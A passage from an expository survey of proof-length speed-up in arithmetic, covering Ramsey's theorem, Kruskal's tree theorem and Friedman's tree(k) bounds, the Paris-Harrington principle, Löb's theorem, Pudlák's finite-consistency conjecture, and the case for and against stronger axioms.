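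Fischer connects these results with deflationism, the philosophical view that truth has no underlying nature and that the word "true" only lets us express things, such as generalizations, that we otherwise could not. He proposes that a non-elementary speed-up is enough to show that a truth predicate has made a theory more expressive, and that the lack of one suggests the axioms are inadequate. The second part is harder to accept now that we know about CT⁻. Its axioms state generalizations about all sentences, which the axioms in the first row do not, yet neither theory has more than a polynomial speed-up, so a theory can apparently express more without making proofs much shorter.

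### Ramsey's theorem for pairs

By Ramsey's theorem for pairs, if we colour every pair of natural numbers red or blue, there is an infinite set of numbers whose pairs all have the same colour. Logicians usually study such theorems over RCA₀, a weak second-order theory in which only computable properties define sets and induction is restricted to Σ1 formulas (which may mention sets).

Ludovic Patey and Keita Yokoyama proved that adding Ramsey's theorem to RCA₀ yields no new ∀Σ⁰₂ sentences. Such a sentence says that for all numbers and sets of numbers, there is a number x such that a property checkable by calculation holds for x and every number y. Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama (2020), in *Ramsey's theorem for pairs, collection, and proof size*, gave a polynomial-time algorithm for translating proofs of these sentences that use Ramsey's theorem into proofs in RCA₀, so the theorem shortens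 them at most polynomially. They point out that a large speed-up would have made Patey and Yokoyama's result less relevant in practice, since eliminating Ramsey's theorem from a proof might have made it impossibly long.

Ramsey's theorem is not conservative for more complicated sentences, because it implies a principle called Σ⁰₂ collection, which RCA₀ does not prove. So by the dichotomy, it shortens the proofs of some theorems of RCA₀ beyond every computable bound, but those theorems are not of the form ∀Σ⁰₂. Le Houérou and Patey's article is about the wider class ∀Σ⁰₃, with collection added to the base theory, where a polynomial-time translation is again available.

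The speed-up also depends on the base theory. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues considered RCA₀*, which has less induction than RCA₀ but includes an axiom that 2^x exists for every x. Ramsey's theorem still proves no new ∀Σ⁰₂ sentences over this theory, but it has a non-elementary speed-up, even for Σ1 sentences.

This speed-up again involves an initial segment of the numbers. RCA₀* cannot prove that every infinite set has finite subsets of all sizes. The numbers x such that every infinite set has a subset of size x form an initial segment, which RCA₀* can prove is closed under multiplication but not under exponentiation. With Ramsey's theorem added, it can prove that if x is in the segment, so is 2^x. This comes from the finite version of the theorem, in which the number of points needed to guarantee k points whose pairs all have the same colour is roughly exponential in k. For the related principle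 that every infinite partial order has an infinite chain or an infinite antichain, the corresponding number is only polynomial in k, and the speed-up is at most polynomial.

Kołodziejczyk and Sun (2026), in *The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size*, found which part of Ramsey's theorem causes the speed-up. Call a colouring stable if, for each number, all but finitely many of the pairs containing it have the same colour. Ramsey's theorem follows from two weaker statements:

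- For every colouring, there is an infinite set on which the colouring is stable.
- For every stable colouring, there is an infinite set whose pairs all have the same colour.

Over RCA₀*, the first statement alone has non-elementary speed-up, while the second has at most polynomial speed-up for ∀Π⁰₃ sentences (the same class as the ∀Σ⁰₂ sentences described above).

### Between polynomial and non-elementary, and beyond

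Kołodziejczyk, Wong and Yokoyama observed that prominent conservative extensions in arithmetic typically have either at most a polynomial speed-up or one like the tower function. The examples with Fuchino's formula show that this pattern does not hold for all conservative extensions.

*Speedups for Presburger Arithmetic and Real Closed Fields* describes a natural case in between. One can axiomatize Presburger arithmetic with a few basic facts about addition and either the induction scheme or a separate axiom for each prime p, which says that every number leaves one of the remainders 0, …, p − 1 when divided by p. Both axiomatizations prove the same sentences. With induction, the statement that every number can be divided with remainder by every y from 1 to 2^(2^n) has a proof of length polynomial in n. With the prime axioms, any proof must use the axiom for some prime above 2^(2^(n−1)), which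 takes more than 2^(2^(n−1)) symbols to write out. Induction therefore gives at least a double exponential speed-up, within the triple exponential limit mentioned earlier.

Much larger speed-ups may also occur naturally. *Lévy-Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀* (2026) mentions a conservation result, connected with the typed programming language System F, whose speed-up exceeds every computable function that full second-order arithmetic proves total. The paper itself is about Lévy-Montague reflection, a principle that yields no new Π¹₁ sentences when added to WKL₀, another weak second-order theory. The size of the speed-up from this principle is an open problem, and the upper bound given by the proof is also far beyond the tower function.

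### Higher-order proofs in first-order form

In *Efficiently Simulating Higher-Order Arithmetic by a First-Order Theory Modulo*, Guillaume Burel asks how much of the brevity of higher-order proofs comes from calculation. Burel measures proofs in steps and uses deduction modulo, a method that treats two formulas as the same if the rewriting rules accompanying the proof convert one into the other. These conversions don't count as steps, because a computer can redo them when it checks the proof. To prevent the rules from hiding an entire proof, Burel requires the number of conversions to be at most polynomial in the size of a formula.

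Even simple rules of this kind can save any number of steps. Let Add(x, y, z) mean that x + y = z, and take two rules:

- Add(0, y, y) becomes "true".
- Add(S(x), y, S(z)) becomes Add(x, y, z).

With these rules, every sentence Add(**n**, **n**, **2n**) has a one-step proof. If we replace the rules with any finite list of equivalent axioms, no fixed number of steps is enough for all n.

Burel's main theorem is that, for each i, there is a finite set of rewriting rules and a constant c such that every k-step proof in ith-order arithmetic, Z_i, can be turned into a proof of at most ck steps in a first-order system. This system has finitely many axioms, including a single induction axiom. Terms of its language stand for formulas, and the rules decode them. For example, if A and B are terms for two conditions, the rules convert "x is in A ∪ B" into "x is in A or x is in B". Another rule converts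 "x is in the set that A defines" into the condition that A stands for, so each instance of comprehension has a proof of a few steps, however long the condition is.

The system is first-order in form, but its terms and rules encode sets and comprehension. It proves the same theorems as Z_i, including Con(PA) when i is at least 1, so the result does not show that adding computation to PA is enough to match the proofs of Z_i.

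Burel divides the speed-up of Z_i over Z_{i−1} into two parts. If we turn the rules into ordinary axioms, again finite in number, some proofs become longer by an unbounded number of steps because they must include the decoding. This part of the speed-up is due to calculation. But the system with the rules as axioms still has an unbounded speed-up over Z_{i−1}, even though every calculation step now counts toward the length of a proof. Burel concludes that the real source of the shorter proofs is the ability to reason about higher-order objects, even when first-order terms represent them.

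## Theorems about trees and colourings whose proofs in arithmetic are very long

Logicians constructed most of the sentences in the earlier examples to compare theories. Speed-up also occurs for instances of theorems about trees and colourings, which have nothing to do with proofs. Each instance is a statement that a number with a certain property exists. A calculation can check whether a given number has the property, but the smallest such number may be so large that every proof from weak axioms is very long.

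### From the size of a number to the length of a proof

Each instance of the Paris–Harrington principle is a Σ1 sentence, which is true if some number, called a witness, has the required property. PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, as do much weaker theories. Freund (2017), in *Proof lengths for instances of the Paris–Harrington principle*, points out that it is therefore pointless to ask whether a weak theory proves such an instance, but one can still ask whether the instance has a short proof.

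In *Clarification of Smith Article*, a posting to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Friedman (2006) defines a number #(T, p) for each theory T and length p. Each Σ1 sentence that T proves with at most p symbols has a smallest witness, and #(T, p) is the largest of these witnesses. If the smallest witness for a Σ1 sentence φ is greater than #(T, p), then T has no proof of φ with p symbols or fewer.

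To use this, we need an upper bound on #(T, p). Freund gives a general method for finding one, using a stronger theory U that proves reflection for the Σ1 theorems of T. He measures proofs by their code numbers, but much the same argument works if we count symbols instead.

1. U proves that every Σ1 sentence with a proof in T is true, and so has a witness.
2. Only finitely many proofs have at most p symbols. So U proves that #(T, p) exists for every p.
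3. Let φ(n) say that some number has a property that depends on n, and let w(n) be the smallest such number. If T proves φ(**n**) in at most f(n) symbols, then w(n) ≤ #(T, f(n)).
4. If U proves f total, it also proves that #(T, f(n)) exists for every n. So if w eventually outgrows every function that U proves total, T can prove φ(**n**) in f(n) symbols for only finitely many n.

### The fast-growing hierarchy

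To measure witnesses, logicians use a standard series of functions. It begins with F_0(x) = x + 1, and each later function applies the one before it x + 1 times, starting from x. So F_1(x) = 2x + 1. Applying F_1 turns x + 1 into 2(x + 1), and x + 1 such doublings give

F_2(x) = 2^(x+1) · (x + 1) − 1.

| x | F_0(x) | F_1(x) | F_2(x) | F_3(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 2,047 |
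| 2 | 3 | 5 | 23 | a number with about 121 million digits |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | 63 | more than 2^(2^(2^70)) |

For example, F_3(2) is F_2(F_2(F_2(2))). F_2(2) = 23, and F_2(23) = 402,653,183. Applying F_2 once more gives a number with 121 million digits.

The function F_ω(x) = F_{x+1}(x) comes after all of these and grows about as fast as the Ackermann-style function in Boolos's inference. The labels then continue through the infinite ordinals ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on, then ω · 2, ω², ω^ω and ever taller towers of ω's. The first ordinal above all the towers is ε₀.

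F_{α+1} again applies F_α x + 1 times. If a label has no immediate predecessor, x determines which earlier function to use. In Freund's version, F_{ω·2}(x) is F_{ω+x+1}(x), F_{ω²}(x) is F_{ω·(x+1)}(x), and F_{ω^ω}(x) is F_{ω^(x+1)}(x). For ε₀, the earlier label is a tower of x + 1 ω's. This gives

F_{ε₀}(1) = F_{ω^ω}(1) = F_{ω²}(1) = F_{ω·2}(1) = F_{ω+2}(1) = F_{ω+1}(F_{ω+1}(1)).

Here F_{ω+1}(1) = F_ω(F_ω(1)) = F_ω(7) = F_8(7), so F_{ε₀}(1) = F_{ω+1}(F_8(7)). In 1980 the *Guinness Book of World Records* listed Graham's number as the largest number ever used in a serious proof. Kihara (2020) notes in *Lower bounds for tree(4) and tree(5)* that Graham's number is less than F_{ω+1}(64). Since 64 is less than F_8(7), F_{ε₀}(1) is already greater than Graham's number.

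PA proves F_α total for each α below ε₀. Kreisel, Wainer and Schwichtenberg showed that F_{ε₀} eventually outgrows every function that PA proves total. Restricting induction lowers the limit. IΣ_n is PA with induction only for Σ_n formulas, which begin with at most n alternating blocks of quantifiers, starting with "there is". It proves F_α total only for α below a tower of n ω's.

A PA proof with p symbols cannot contain a formula with more than p quantifiers, so it uses no more induction than IΣ_p allows. As a rule of thumb, it cannot establish the existence of a number much larger than F_{ε₀}(p).

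### Kruskal's tree theorem

In a finite rooted tree, the vertices branch out from one vertex called the root. Two vertices meet at the last vertex shared by their paths from the root. One tree embeds in another if we can send its vertices to different vertices of the other tree so that meeting points go to meeting points. *A Lower Bound for Kruskal's Weak Tree Function* (Giroux, 2026) gives a small example. Let A be a root with three leaves, and let B be a root with two children, one of which has two leaves. Both trees have three leaves, but A does not embed in B, because two of B's leaves meet above the root.

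Joseph Kruskal proved in 1960 that every infinite sequence of finite trees contains a tree that embeds in a later one. Simpson's *Nichtbeweisbarkeit von gewissen kombinatorischen Eigenschaften endlicher Bäume* ("Unprovability of certain combinatorial properties of finite trees", 1985) presents a later proof by Crispin Nash-Williams that takes about two pages. A sequence is bad if no tree in it embeds in a later one.

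1. Suppose that an infinite bad sequence exists. Among all trees that begin one, let T_1 have as few vertices as possible. Among all trees that can follow T_1 in an infinite bad sequence, let T_2 have as few vertices as possible, and so on.
2. Remove the root from each T_i, which leaves a finite list of smaller trees. No infinite bad sequence consists of these smaller trees, since we could use it to replace the end of T_1, T_2, T_3, … and contradict the choices in step 1.
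3. By a lemma of Graham Higman, the same is true of finite lists of the smaller trees. So for some i < j, the trees on T_i's list embed in different trees on T_j's list.
4. Sending the root of T_i to the root of T_j completes an embedding of T_i in T_j. So the sequence is not bad after all.

Step 1 refers to all infinite sequences of trees. Second-order arithmetic can express statements about such sequences and has the comprehension axioms the proof needs. ATR, a weaker second-order theory, can repeat ACA₀'s comprehension along any well-ordering, but Simpson shows that it cannot prove Kruskal's theorem.

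### Friedman's finite form

Kruskal's theorem is about infinite sequences, so PA cannot state it directly. Friedman found a version about finite sequences:

*For every k there is an n such that, if T_1, …, T_n are trees and each T_i has at most k + i vertices, then some T_i embeds in a later T_j.*

This follows from Kruskal's theorem. Suppose that for some k there were bad sequences of every finite length that obey the size limit. Since there are only finitely many choices for T_1, one of them begins arbitrarily long bad sequences. Repeating the argument for T_2, T_3 and so on gives an infinite bad sequence, which contradicts the theorem.

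*Unprovability in Mathematics* (2021) explains that PA can state the finite form but cannot prove it for all k at once. PA does prove it for each fixed k, because each instance is a true Σ1 sentence. Let tree(k) be the length of the longest bad sequence that obeys the size limit, so that tree(k) + 1 is the smallest witness.

| k | tree(k) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | at least 844,424,930,131,960 |
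| 4 | more than F_{ε₀}(Graham's number) |

For k = 2, the longest sequence consists of a chain of three vertices, a root with three leaves, a root with two, a root with one, and a single vertex. Friedman tried k = 3 by hand and expected the maximum length to be well under 100. Giroux's much longer sequence uses trees with two long branches. Shortening the right branch by one vertex allows the left branch to grow to the size limit. The left branch can then lose one vertex at a time. Each such round roughly doubles the position in the sequence, and a pair of branches 46 vertices long allows 46 rounds.

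Kihara wrote out the proof for k = 4 after finding many articles about the size of such numbers but no complete proof. By the rule of thumb, his bound suggests that a proof in PA for k = 4 needs a number of symbols something like Graham's number, though he does not calculate proof lengths.

### How long the proofs in PA are

Accounts of speed-up often claim that PA's shortest proof for k = 10 has at least tower(1,000) symbols. In *Predicatively Unfeasible Integers* (1998), Friedman recalls claiming that the smallest witness is gigantic for k as small as 11, but says he "didn't publish a specific result".

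The figure for k = 10 follows from a bound Friedman later stated for a smaller k. In *Integer Thresholds in FFF* (2006), he states that any proof in PA that tree(4) exists has at least A(10) symbols, where A is a one-variable form of the Ackermann function. In the numbering of Boolos's function f, A(10) is f(10, 10), while f(4, 4) is already a tower of 65,536 twos. The bound carries over to k = 10 because trees with at most i + 4 vertices also have at most i + 10. Any n that works for k = 10 therefore works for k = 4, and a few more lines turn a proof for k = 10 into a proof for k = 4. The posting does not include a proof of the bound.

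Friedman says that the theory ACA has a proof for k = 4 with at most 10,000 symbols. ACA has the same comprehension axioms as ACA₀, but also has induction for every formula of its language. Second-order arithmetic includes ACA, so it has this proof too. For k = 10, second-order arithmetic can prove Kruskal's theorem, derive the finite form for every k, and substitute 10. The size of k hardly affects the length of this proof, just as the size of f(5, 5) did not matter in Boolos's proof.

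Stronger theories have the same difficulty as PA when k is slightly larger. Friedman gives A(10) as a lower bound on the length of proofs in ATR that tree(5) exists.

### Trees with labels

Rick Smith published a related result of Friedman's in 1985. It concerns sequences of trees in which T_i has at most i vertices, each vertex has a label from 1 to 6, and embeddings must preserve the labels. Friedman's *a very exciting claim 1* (2006) recounts that a sequence of some length n is long enough to guarantee an embedding. Any proof that such an n exists has at least tower(1,000) symbols in ACA₀ with a strong form of induction along well-orderings, a much stronger theory than PA.

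*Sigma01/optimal* (Friedman 2006) sketches a proof that three labels are enough for the same bound. Two labels are not enough, because the longest bad sequence then has only three trees, for example a vertex labelled 1, then two joined vertices labelled 2, then a single vertex labelled 2.

Let TREE(3) be the length of the longest bad sequence with three labels. Let p be the longest running time of any program that B can prove to halt with a proof of at most tower(1,000) symbols. Friedman derives a far larger lower bound for ATR, which is weaker than B.

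1. B proves that there is a number greater than #(ATR, p), using at most tower(2,000) symbols. Let q be the smallest such number.
2. TREE(3) is greater than any smallest witness that B can establish with a proof of that length, so it is greater than q. (This uses a version of Friedman's bound with 2,000 in place of 1,000.)
3. If ATR proved that TREE(3) exists in at most p symbols, TREE(3) would be less than q.

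So a proof in ATR that TREE(3) exists needs more than p symbols. By contrast, Friedman estimates that if we extend B's induction to all formulas, a proof needs at most "a perfectly normal number like a trillion" symbols. He concludes that the stronger a natural theory is, the fewer symbols the proof needs, at least up to theories slightly stronger than B.

### The Paris-Harrington principle

Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington found an earlier example in 1977. It strengthens the finite version of Ramsey's theorem, which the last section used for pairs. Call a non-empty set of numbers large if it has at least as many elements as its smallest element. For example, {3, 7, 20} is large, but {4, 7, 20} is not. The principle states:

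*For all k, m and n there is an N such that, however we colour the n-element subsets of {0, …, N − 1} with k colours, there is a large set with at least m elements whose n-element subsets all have the same colour.*

Paris and Harrington proved that this principle is true but not provable in PA. As with the trees, PA proves each instance. Robert Solovay and Jussi Ketonen related the smallest N to the fast-growing hierarchy. In Freund's version of their result, if we colour 18-element subsets with eight colours and want a set of at least 19 elements, N must be at least F_{ε₀}(15).

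Freund asks how much induction a short proof of an instance needs. He takes m = n + 1, and the table gives his bounds on the smallest code number of a proof for all sufficiently large n.

| Theory | Number of colours | Smallest code number |
|---|---|---|
| IΣ_{n−1} | either number below | at most a primitive recursive function of n |
| IΣ_{n−2} | 10^(35(n−2)²) | more than F_{ε₀}(n − 3) |
| IΣ_{n−2} | 8 | open |
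| IΣ_{n−3} | 8 | more than F_{ε₀}(n − 4) |

One more level of induction therefore makes an enormous difference. But for eight colours, nobody knows whether the change comes between IΣ_{n−3} and IΣ_{n−2} or between IΣ_{n−2} and IΣ_{n−1}.

The general method applies to one theory at a time, but the theory in these results changes with n. Freund therefore uses "slow proofs", which he derives from work by Sy-David Friedman, Michael Rathjen and Andreas Weiermann. A slow proof is a pair of an ordinary proof in IΣ_{n+1} and the number F_{ε₀}(n), so proofs that use more induction include a larger number. Let U be PA plus reflection for Σ1 sentences with slow proofs. Freund shows that if U proves a function g total, then g(F_{ε₀}(n − 1)) ≤ F_{ε₀}(n) for all large n.

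His argument is simplest for the sentence "F_{ε₀}(n) exists".

1. Suppose that IΣ_n proves this sentence with a code number of at most F_{ε₀}(n − 1).
2. Pairing this proof with the number F_{ε₀}(n − 1) gives a slow proof.
3. By the general method, the witness F_{ε₀}(n) is then less than g(F_{ε₀}(n − 1)), for some fixed function g that U proves total.
4. For large n, this contradicts Freund's inequality.

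These bounds compare parts of PA. PA contains every IΣ_{n−1}, so it also has the shorter proofs of the Paris-Harrington instances. Freund and Pakhomov show that PA proves "F_{ε₀}(n) exists" in a number of symbols polynomial in n. Proofs in second-order arithmetic need about log n symbols, so its advantage over PA on these sentences is at most roughly exponential, far smaller than its advantage on Friedman's statements about trees.

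Freund also argues that the proofs in IΣ_{n−2} cannot follow a natural idea. If one intelligible idea produced all of them, one should be able to confirm by elementary reasoning that it works for every n, but elementary reasoning cannot prove that such fast-growing functions are total. The argument depends on what counts as natural, and Freund has no complete formal criterion for that.

He concedes that "sufficiently large" might mean numbers too large for his theorem to matter in practice. Friedman's bounds apply to specific sentences, but Freund notes that such figures may depend on how one formalizes proofs and are hard to establish in full detail.

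### Ordinary theorems and stronger axioms

Kruskal's theorem is ordinary mathematics, but few mathematicians would single out the case of trees with at most i + 4 vertices unless they were interested in the size of the number. The method also needs a witness, which Π1 sentences do not have. It therefore does not apply to the Π1 form of the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough for any map.

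Pudlak notes that all known proofs of the four colour theorem are long. Showing that it has no short proof in a theory such as ZF would be an ideal result for the subject, but in 1998 he called this "a very distant goal". He wrote that the known lower bounds were for artificial statements, or for natural statements in very weak systems. Friedman's lower bounds for statements about trees are a partial exception, depending on whether those statements count as natural. For ordinary open problems, no comparable lower bound is known in PA or any stronger theory.

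There is also little evidence that stronger axioms would help most mathematicians in practice. Simpson reports that ACA₀ is enough to develop all applicable mathematics and large parts of ordinary mathematics, including continuous functions of several real variables, the Riemann integral, countable fields and the theory of separable Banach spaces. In *predicative foundations*, an exchange on the same mailing list as Friedman's postings, one participant estimates that core mathematics is "99% predicative", meaning roughly that it avoids defining a set by referring to a collection that contains that set. Another replies that core mathematics is then probably 99% ACA₀ as well.

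The percentages are impressions, and Simpson's survey covers which theorems a theory proves, not how long the proofs are. ACA₀ has non-elementary speed-up over PA, so mathematicians who reason about sets of numbers may already have shorter proofs.

A mathematician who gives up stronger axioms and accepts only what ATR proves has to do without Kruskal's theorem, and by Friedman's bound could never write out a proof that tree(5) exists. Friedman sent Nash-Williams's proof of the theorem to Errett Bishop, who worked on rebuilding analysis by constructive methods, and Bishop agreed that it was far from constructive.

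## What a limited reasoner gains by relying on a stronger theory

Suppose a reasoner accepts PA, can read or write at most ten million symbols, and is given a proof of Con_PA(tower(6)) in PA + Con(PA). Under the assumptions used earlier, this proof has about a million symbols, while every proof in PA has at least 2^(2^65,534). The reasoner can therefore read the proof it was given, but it could never prove the sentence from the axioms it accepts, even though the sentence is a theorem of PA.

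Let T be the reasoner's own theory, S a stronger theory that contains T, and φ the sentence with the short proof in S. The reasoner can easily check this proof, and T can prove Pr_S(φ) using a number of symbols polynomial in its length. The reasoner then has to infer φ from "S proves φ".

A reasoner can rely on a stronger theory S by accepting its axioms as true and reasoning in S. Alternatively, it can use S as an instrument and assume only that certain theorems of S are true. The second approach is no more cautious when S = PA + Con(PA), because even the consistency of S implies Con(PA). It is more cautious when S has axioms that the reasoner doubts, such as large cardinal axioms.

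### Consistency is enough for Π1 sentences

Suppose that φ is a Π1 sentence "for all x, ψ(x)", where a calculation can check ψ for each number. If S proves φ and is consistent, φ is true:

1. Suppose φ is false. Then ψ(m) fails for some number m.
2. A calculation confirms this failure. S can carry out the calculation, so it proves ¬ψ(**m**).
3. S also proves φ, and therefore ψ(**m**). So S is inconsistent.

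T can formalize this argument, so T + Con(S) proves Pr_S(φ) → φ for every Π1 sentence φ. Pudlák notes that when S is T, this means T + Con(T) proves reflection for the Π1 theorems of T. If the reasoner assumes Con(S), it can therefore derive φ with little more work than checking the proof in S.

The axioms of S do not have to be true. If PA is consistent, so is PA + ¬Con(PA), and all its Π1 theorems are true even though one of its axioms is false. However, the false axiom is itself a Σ1 theorem, so consistency does not guarantee that Σ1 theorems are true. To rely on these, the reasoner needs the stronger assumption that every Σ1 theorem of S is true (Σ1 reflection for S). For example, a reasoner who accepts only PA can rely on Friedman's short proof in ACA that tree(4) exists if the reasoner also assumes Σ1 reflection for ACA. For more complicated sentences, the reasoner needs reflection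 for sentences of that form.

The reasoner learns that φ is true, which does not always mean that T proves it. T proves every true Σ1 sentence, but the Π1 sentence Con(T) has a one-line proof in T + Con(T) and no proof in T.

A short proof in S is evidence that a sentence is true only under some assumption about S, because an inconsistent theory also has short proofs of every sentence.

### Löb's theorem

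T cannot supply the assumption. By the second incompleteness theorem it does not prove Con(T), so it does not prove the stronger sentence Con(S) either. Martin Löb proved a more general result about reflection in 1955:

*If T proves Pr_T(φ) → φ, then T proves φ.*

The theorem follows from the second incompleteness theorem, applied to T + ¬φ.

1. Suppose T proves Pr_T(φ) → φ but does not prove φ. Then T + ¬φ is consistent.
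2. T + ¬φ proves ¬φ, so it also proves ¬Pr_T(φ), which says that T does not prove φ.
3. If T does not prove φ, adding ¬φ to T causes no contradiction. T can formalize this fact, so T + ¬φ proves its own consistency.
4. A consistent theory of this kind cannot do that, so the supposition in step 1 is false.

T therefore proves Pr_T(φ) → φ (if T proves φ, then φ) only for sentences φ that it already proves. If it proved this implication for every φ, it would prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

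The same restriction applies to S. Every proof in T is also a proof in S, so T proves Pr_T(φ) → Pr_S(φ). If T proved Pr_S(φ) → φ, it would also prove Pr_T(φ) → φ, and by Löb's theorem it would prove φ.

In cases of speed-up, T does prove φ, so it also proves Pr_S(φ) → φ. But as with G, any proof of this implication must be almost as long as T's shortest proof of φ, so it is too long for the reasoner to produce.

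### Certifying S up to a limited length

The reasoner will read only short proofs in S, so it might try to rely on only Con_S(N) for some feasible N. If S is consistent, T proves Con_S(N) for every N.

N must be larger than the length of the proof the reasoner was given, because if ψ(m) fails, the resulting contradiction in S includes both that proof of φ and a verification that ψ(m) fails. Suppose the proof of φ has a million symbols and the verification takes about d³ symbols when m has d binary digits. Since 208³ is just under nine million, Con_S(10,000,000) rules out failures for all m with up to about 208 binary digits. The reasoner therefore learns that ψ(m) holds for every m below 2^208, or about 4 × 10^62. That is far more cases than it could check one by one, though φ also covers every larger m.

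Con_PA(tower(6)) rules out proofs of a contradiction in PA with up to tower(6) symbols. Con_S(10,000,000) would exclude only those short enough for S to verify within the limit, leaving an enormous range of lengths uncertified.

Pudlák proves a similar result for statements φ(x) of the form "x has a quickly checkable certificate". The result uses reflection for S restricted to proofs and numbers of length n. If proofs in T of these restricted principles can be constructed in time polynomial in n, then whenever S proves "for all x, φ(x)", T has a proof of each φ(**m**) with length polynomial in the number of digits of m.

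The other difficulty is the cost of proving Con_S(N). Theories such as PA and ZF prove their own finite consistency statements cheaply, in polynomially many symbols, but in 1986 Pudlák conjectured that they cannot do the same for a theory that proves them consistent. For theories T with true axioms that a program can recognize in polynomial time, the conjecture is:

*If S is T + Con(T), no polynomial in n bounds ‖Con_S(n)‖_T.*

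Pudlák chose to extend T by Con(T) because polynomial-length consistency proofs for such extensions would carry over to repeated extensions. Suppose a theory R has polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n), and S has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n). If T had a contradiction with n symbols, S could prove both that it exists and that it does not. Together, these proofs would give a contradiction in S of polynomial length, which R can rule out. R therefore has polynomial-length proofs of Con_T(n) too. So if every theory had such proofs for its extension by its own consistency statement, it would also have them for the result of repeating that extension any fixed number of times.

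### The connection with P and NP

Proving the conjecture for all such theories would settle famous problems about computation. The class coNP is like NP, except that "no" answers, rather than "yes" answers, have quickly checkable certificates. Whether S is free of contradictions up to length n is a coNP question, because a proof of a contradiction within that length is a certificate for "no".

If NP were equal to coNP, true statements of this kind would also have short certificates. Pudlák shows that one could then construct a theory that encodes these certificates in its axioms. This theory would have polynomial-length proofs of Con_S(n) for every consistent S whose axioms can be recognized quickly, including the theory itself with a statement of its consistency added as an axiom. The conjecture therefore implies NP ≠ coNP, which in turn implies P ≠ NP.

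*Adversarial Problems and the Limits of Uniform Resolution* (2025) describes an intermediate step. The conjecture implies that propositional logic has no optimal proof system, meaning one whose shortest proofs are at most polynomially longer than those of any other system. In *Toward a Characterization of Simulation Between Arithmetic Theories*, Monroe (2026) still treats Pudlák's claim as a conjecture. P ≠ NP was also still unproved on 24 November 2026, when Aaronson (2026) discussed the chances of a proof in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*.

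T cannot prove that it lacks short proofs of these sentences, even if the conjecture is true. An inconsistent theory has short proofs of everything, so a proof in T that T lacks such proofs would also prove Con(T). Monroe describes this as a standard folklore argument.

### Stronger theories that are cheap to certify

Some extensions of T are cheap to certify even though they shorten proofs enormously. Pudlák presents an unpublished theorem of Pavel Hrubeš about sequential theories T with finitely many axioms. Let S be any consistent extension of T with quickly recognizable axioms, and let ρ be the sentence:

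*For every proof of this sentence in S with p symbols, T has a refutation of it with at most 2^p symbols.*

ρ is true, but S does not prove it. Still, for each n, T proves that T + ρ has no proof of a contradiction with at most n symbols, and the length of these proofs in T is polynomial in n.

1. Suppose T refutes ρ in at most n symbols.
2. If proofs are written in binary, there are fewer than n strings shorter than log₂ n. T can check all of them and find that none is a proof of ρ in S. So every proof of ρ in S has some length p for which 2^p is at least n.
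3. The refutation in step 1 is therefore short enough to make ρ true. T can turn this reasoning into a proof of ρ with length polynomial in n.
4. T now has a contradiction of polynomial length, which its short proofs of its own finite consistency exclude.

T does not prove ρ, so by Ehrenfeucht and Mycielski's theorem, no computable function bounds how much T + ρ can shorten proofs of T's theorems. A large speed-up therefore does not by itself make a theory hard to certify.

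Monroe shows that if T has polynomial proofs of its own finite consistency statements, and a certain weak theory of arithmetic proves Con(T) → Con(T + α), then T also has polynomial proofs of the finite consistency statements for T + α. Monroe also shows that if T lacks polynomial proofs of the finite consistency statements for some true extension of T, then it also lacks them for certain weak theories that state the exact longest running time of a halting Turing machine with k states, for any large enough k.

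Freund and Pakhomov found a less artificial example than ρ, using a principle called slow consistency:

*For every x, if F_{ε₀}(x) exists, then IΣ_x is consistent.*

Since F_{ε₀}(x) exists for every x, slow consistency is true exactly when every IΣ_x is consistent, and so exactly when PA is. But PA cannot prove that F_{ε₀} is total, so over PA slow consistency is strictly weaker than Con(PA), though PA still cannot prove it. Iterating the principle along the ordinals up to ε₀ gives a statement equivalent to Con(PA).

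Freund and Pakhomov proved that PA has polynomial-length proofs of the finite consistency statements for PA plus slow consistency. The weak theory IΣ1 proves that, for all x, if F_{ε₀}(x) exists, then this extension of PA has no proof of a contradiction with at most x symbols. For each n, PA then only has to prove that F_{ε₀}(n) exists, which takes a number of symbols polynomial in n.

The result also holds for a slow version of reflection, which lets PA prove the totality of a function that outgrows every function PA proves total on its own. Hrubeš's sentence adds no such function, because true Π1 axioms never do. However, the method cannot refute Pudlák's conjecture for PA. Freund and Pakhomov show that their statement about IΣ1 becomes false if ordinary consistency replaces slow consistency.

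### The case for stronger axioms

When T cannot certify S, the reasoner needs other grounds for relying on S. Gödel discussed such grounds in *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947). He suggested that mathematicians could accept an axiom for its consequences, much as physicists accept a theory. These consequences could include theorems already provable without the axiom, if the new proofs are "considerably simpler and easier to discover" or combine many separate proofs into one. His example was the axioms for the real numbers. Number theorists use them to prove theorems about whole numbers, and sometimes confirm the results later by more laborious elementary methods.

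Speed-up limits what this test can check. Mathematicians can confirm a theorem independently only if a proof without the new axiom is short enough to write down. The evidence therefore comes from theorems whose proofs the axiom shortens moderately, and the reasoner has to extrapolate from them to theorems whose proofs it shortens enormously.

Fuchino thinks speed-up gives even a mathematician who cares only about the theorems of T a reason to study stronger theories, but he thinks not every stronger theory S is suitable. He sees it as a point in favour of large cardinal axioms that nearly all of them fall into a single order of strength, based on which theories prove the consistency of others.

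A proof in S can also help someone find a proof in T. Fuchino's examples include the prime number theorem (there are roughly n/ln n primes below n). Atle Selberg and Paul Erdős found elementary proofs about fifty years after the first proofs, which used complex analysis. Fuchino notes that mathematicians find it much easier to prove a statement when they know a proof exists. He also cites Saharon Shelah's work on the arithmetic of infinite cardinals, in which Shelah proves theorems of ZFC using ideas that come partly from the study of large cardinals.

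These examples are good evidence that strong theories help people discover proofs, but weaker evidence that Gödel's theorem matters in practice, since the proofs in the weaker theory were also short enough to write down. Fuchino describes the speed-up in such cases as slight.

### The case for caution

The mathematician Hermann Weyl wrote in *Mathematics and Logic* (1946), which Fuchino quotes, that doubts about the foundations of mathematics had "directed my interests to fields I considered relatively 'safe'". Fuchino also recounts that Weyl advised Kunihiko Kodaira to rewrite an argument that needed a weak form of the axiom of choice.

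Fuchino lists several advantages of weak theories. Gentzen's consistency proof for PA applies to any mathematics that needs nothing stronger than PA, although the proof itself uses induction up to ε₀. Proofs in some weak theories also yield algorithms for constructing the objects involved. Fuchino remarks that a theory's "consistency strength" could be called its inconsistency strength, because a stronger theory carries a greater risk of contradiction.

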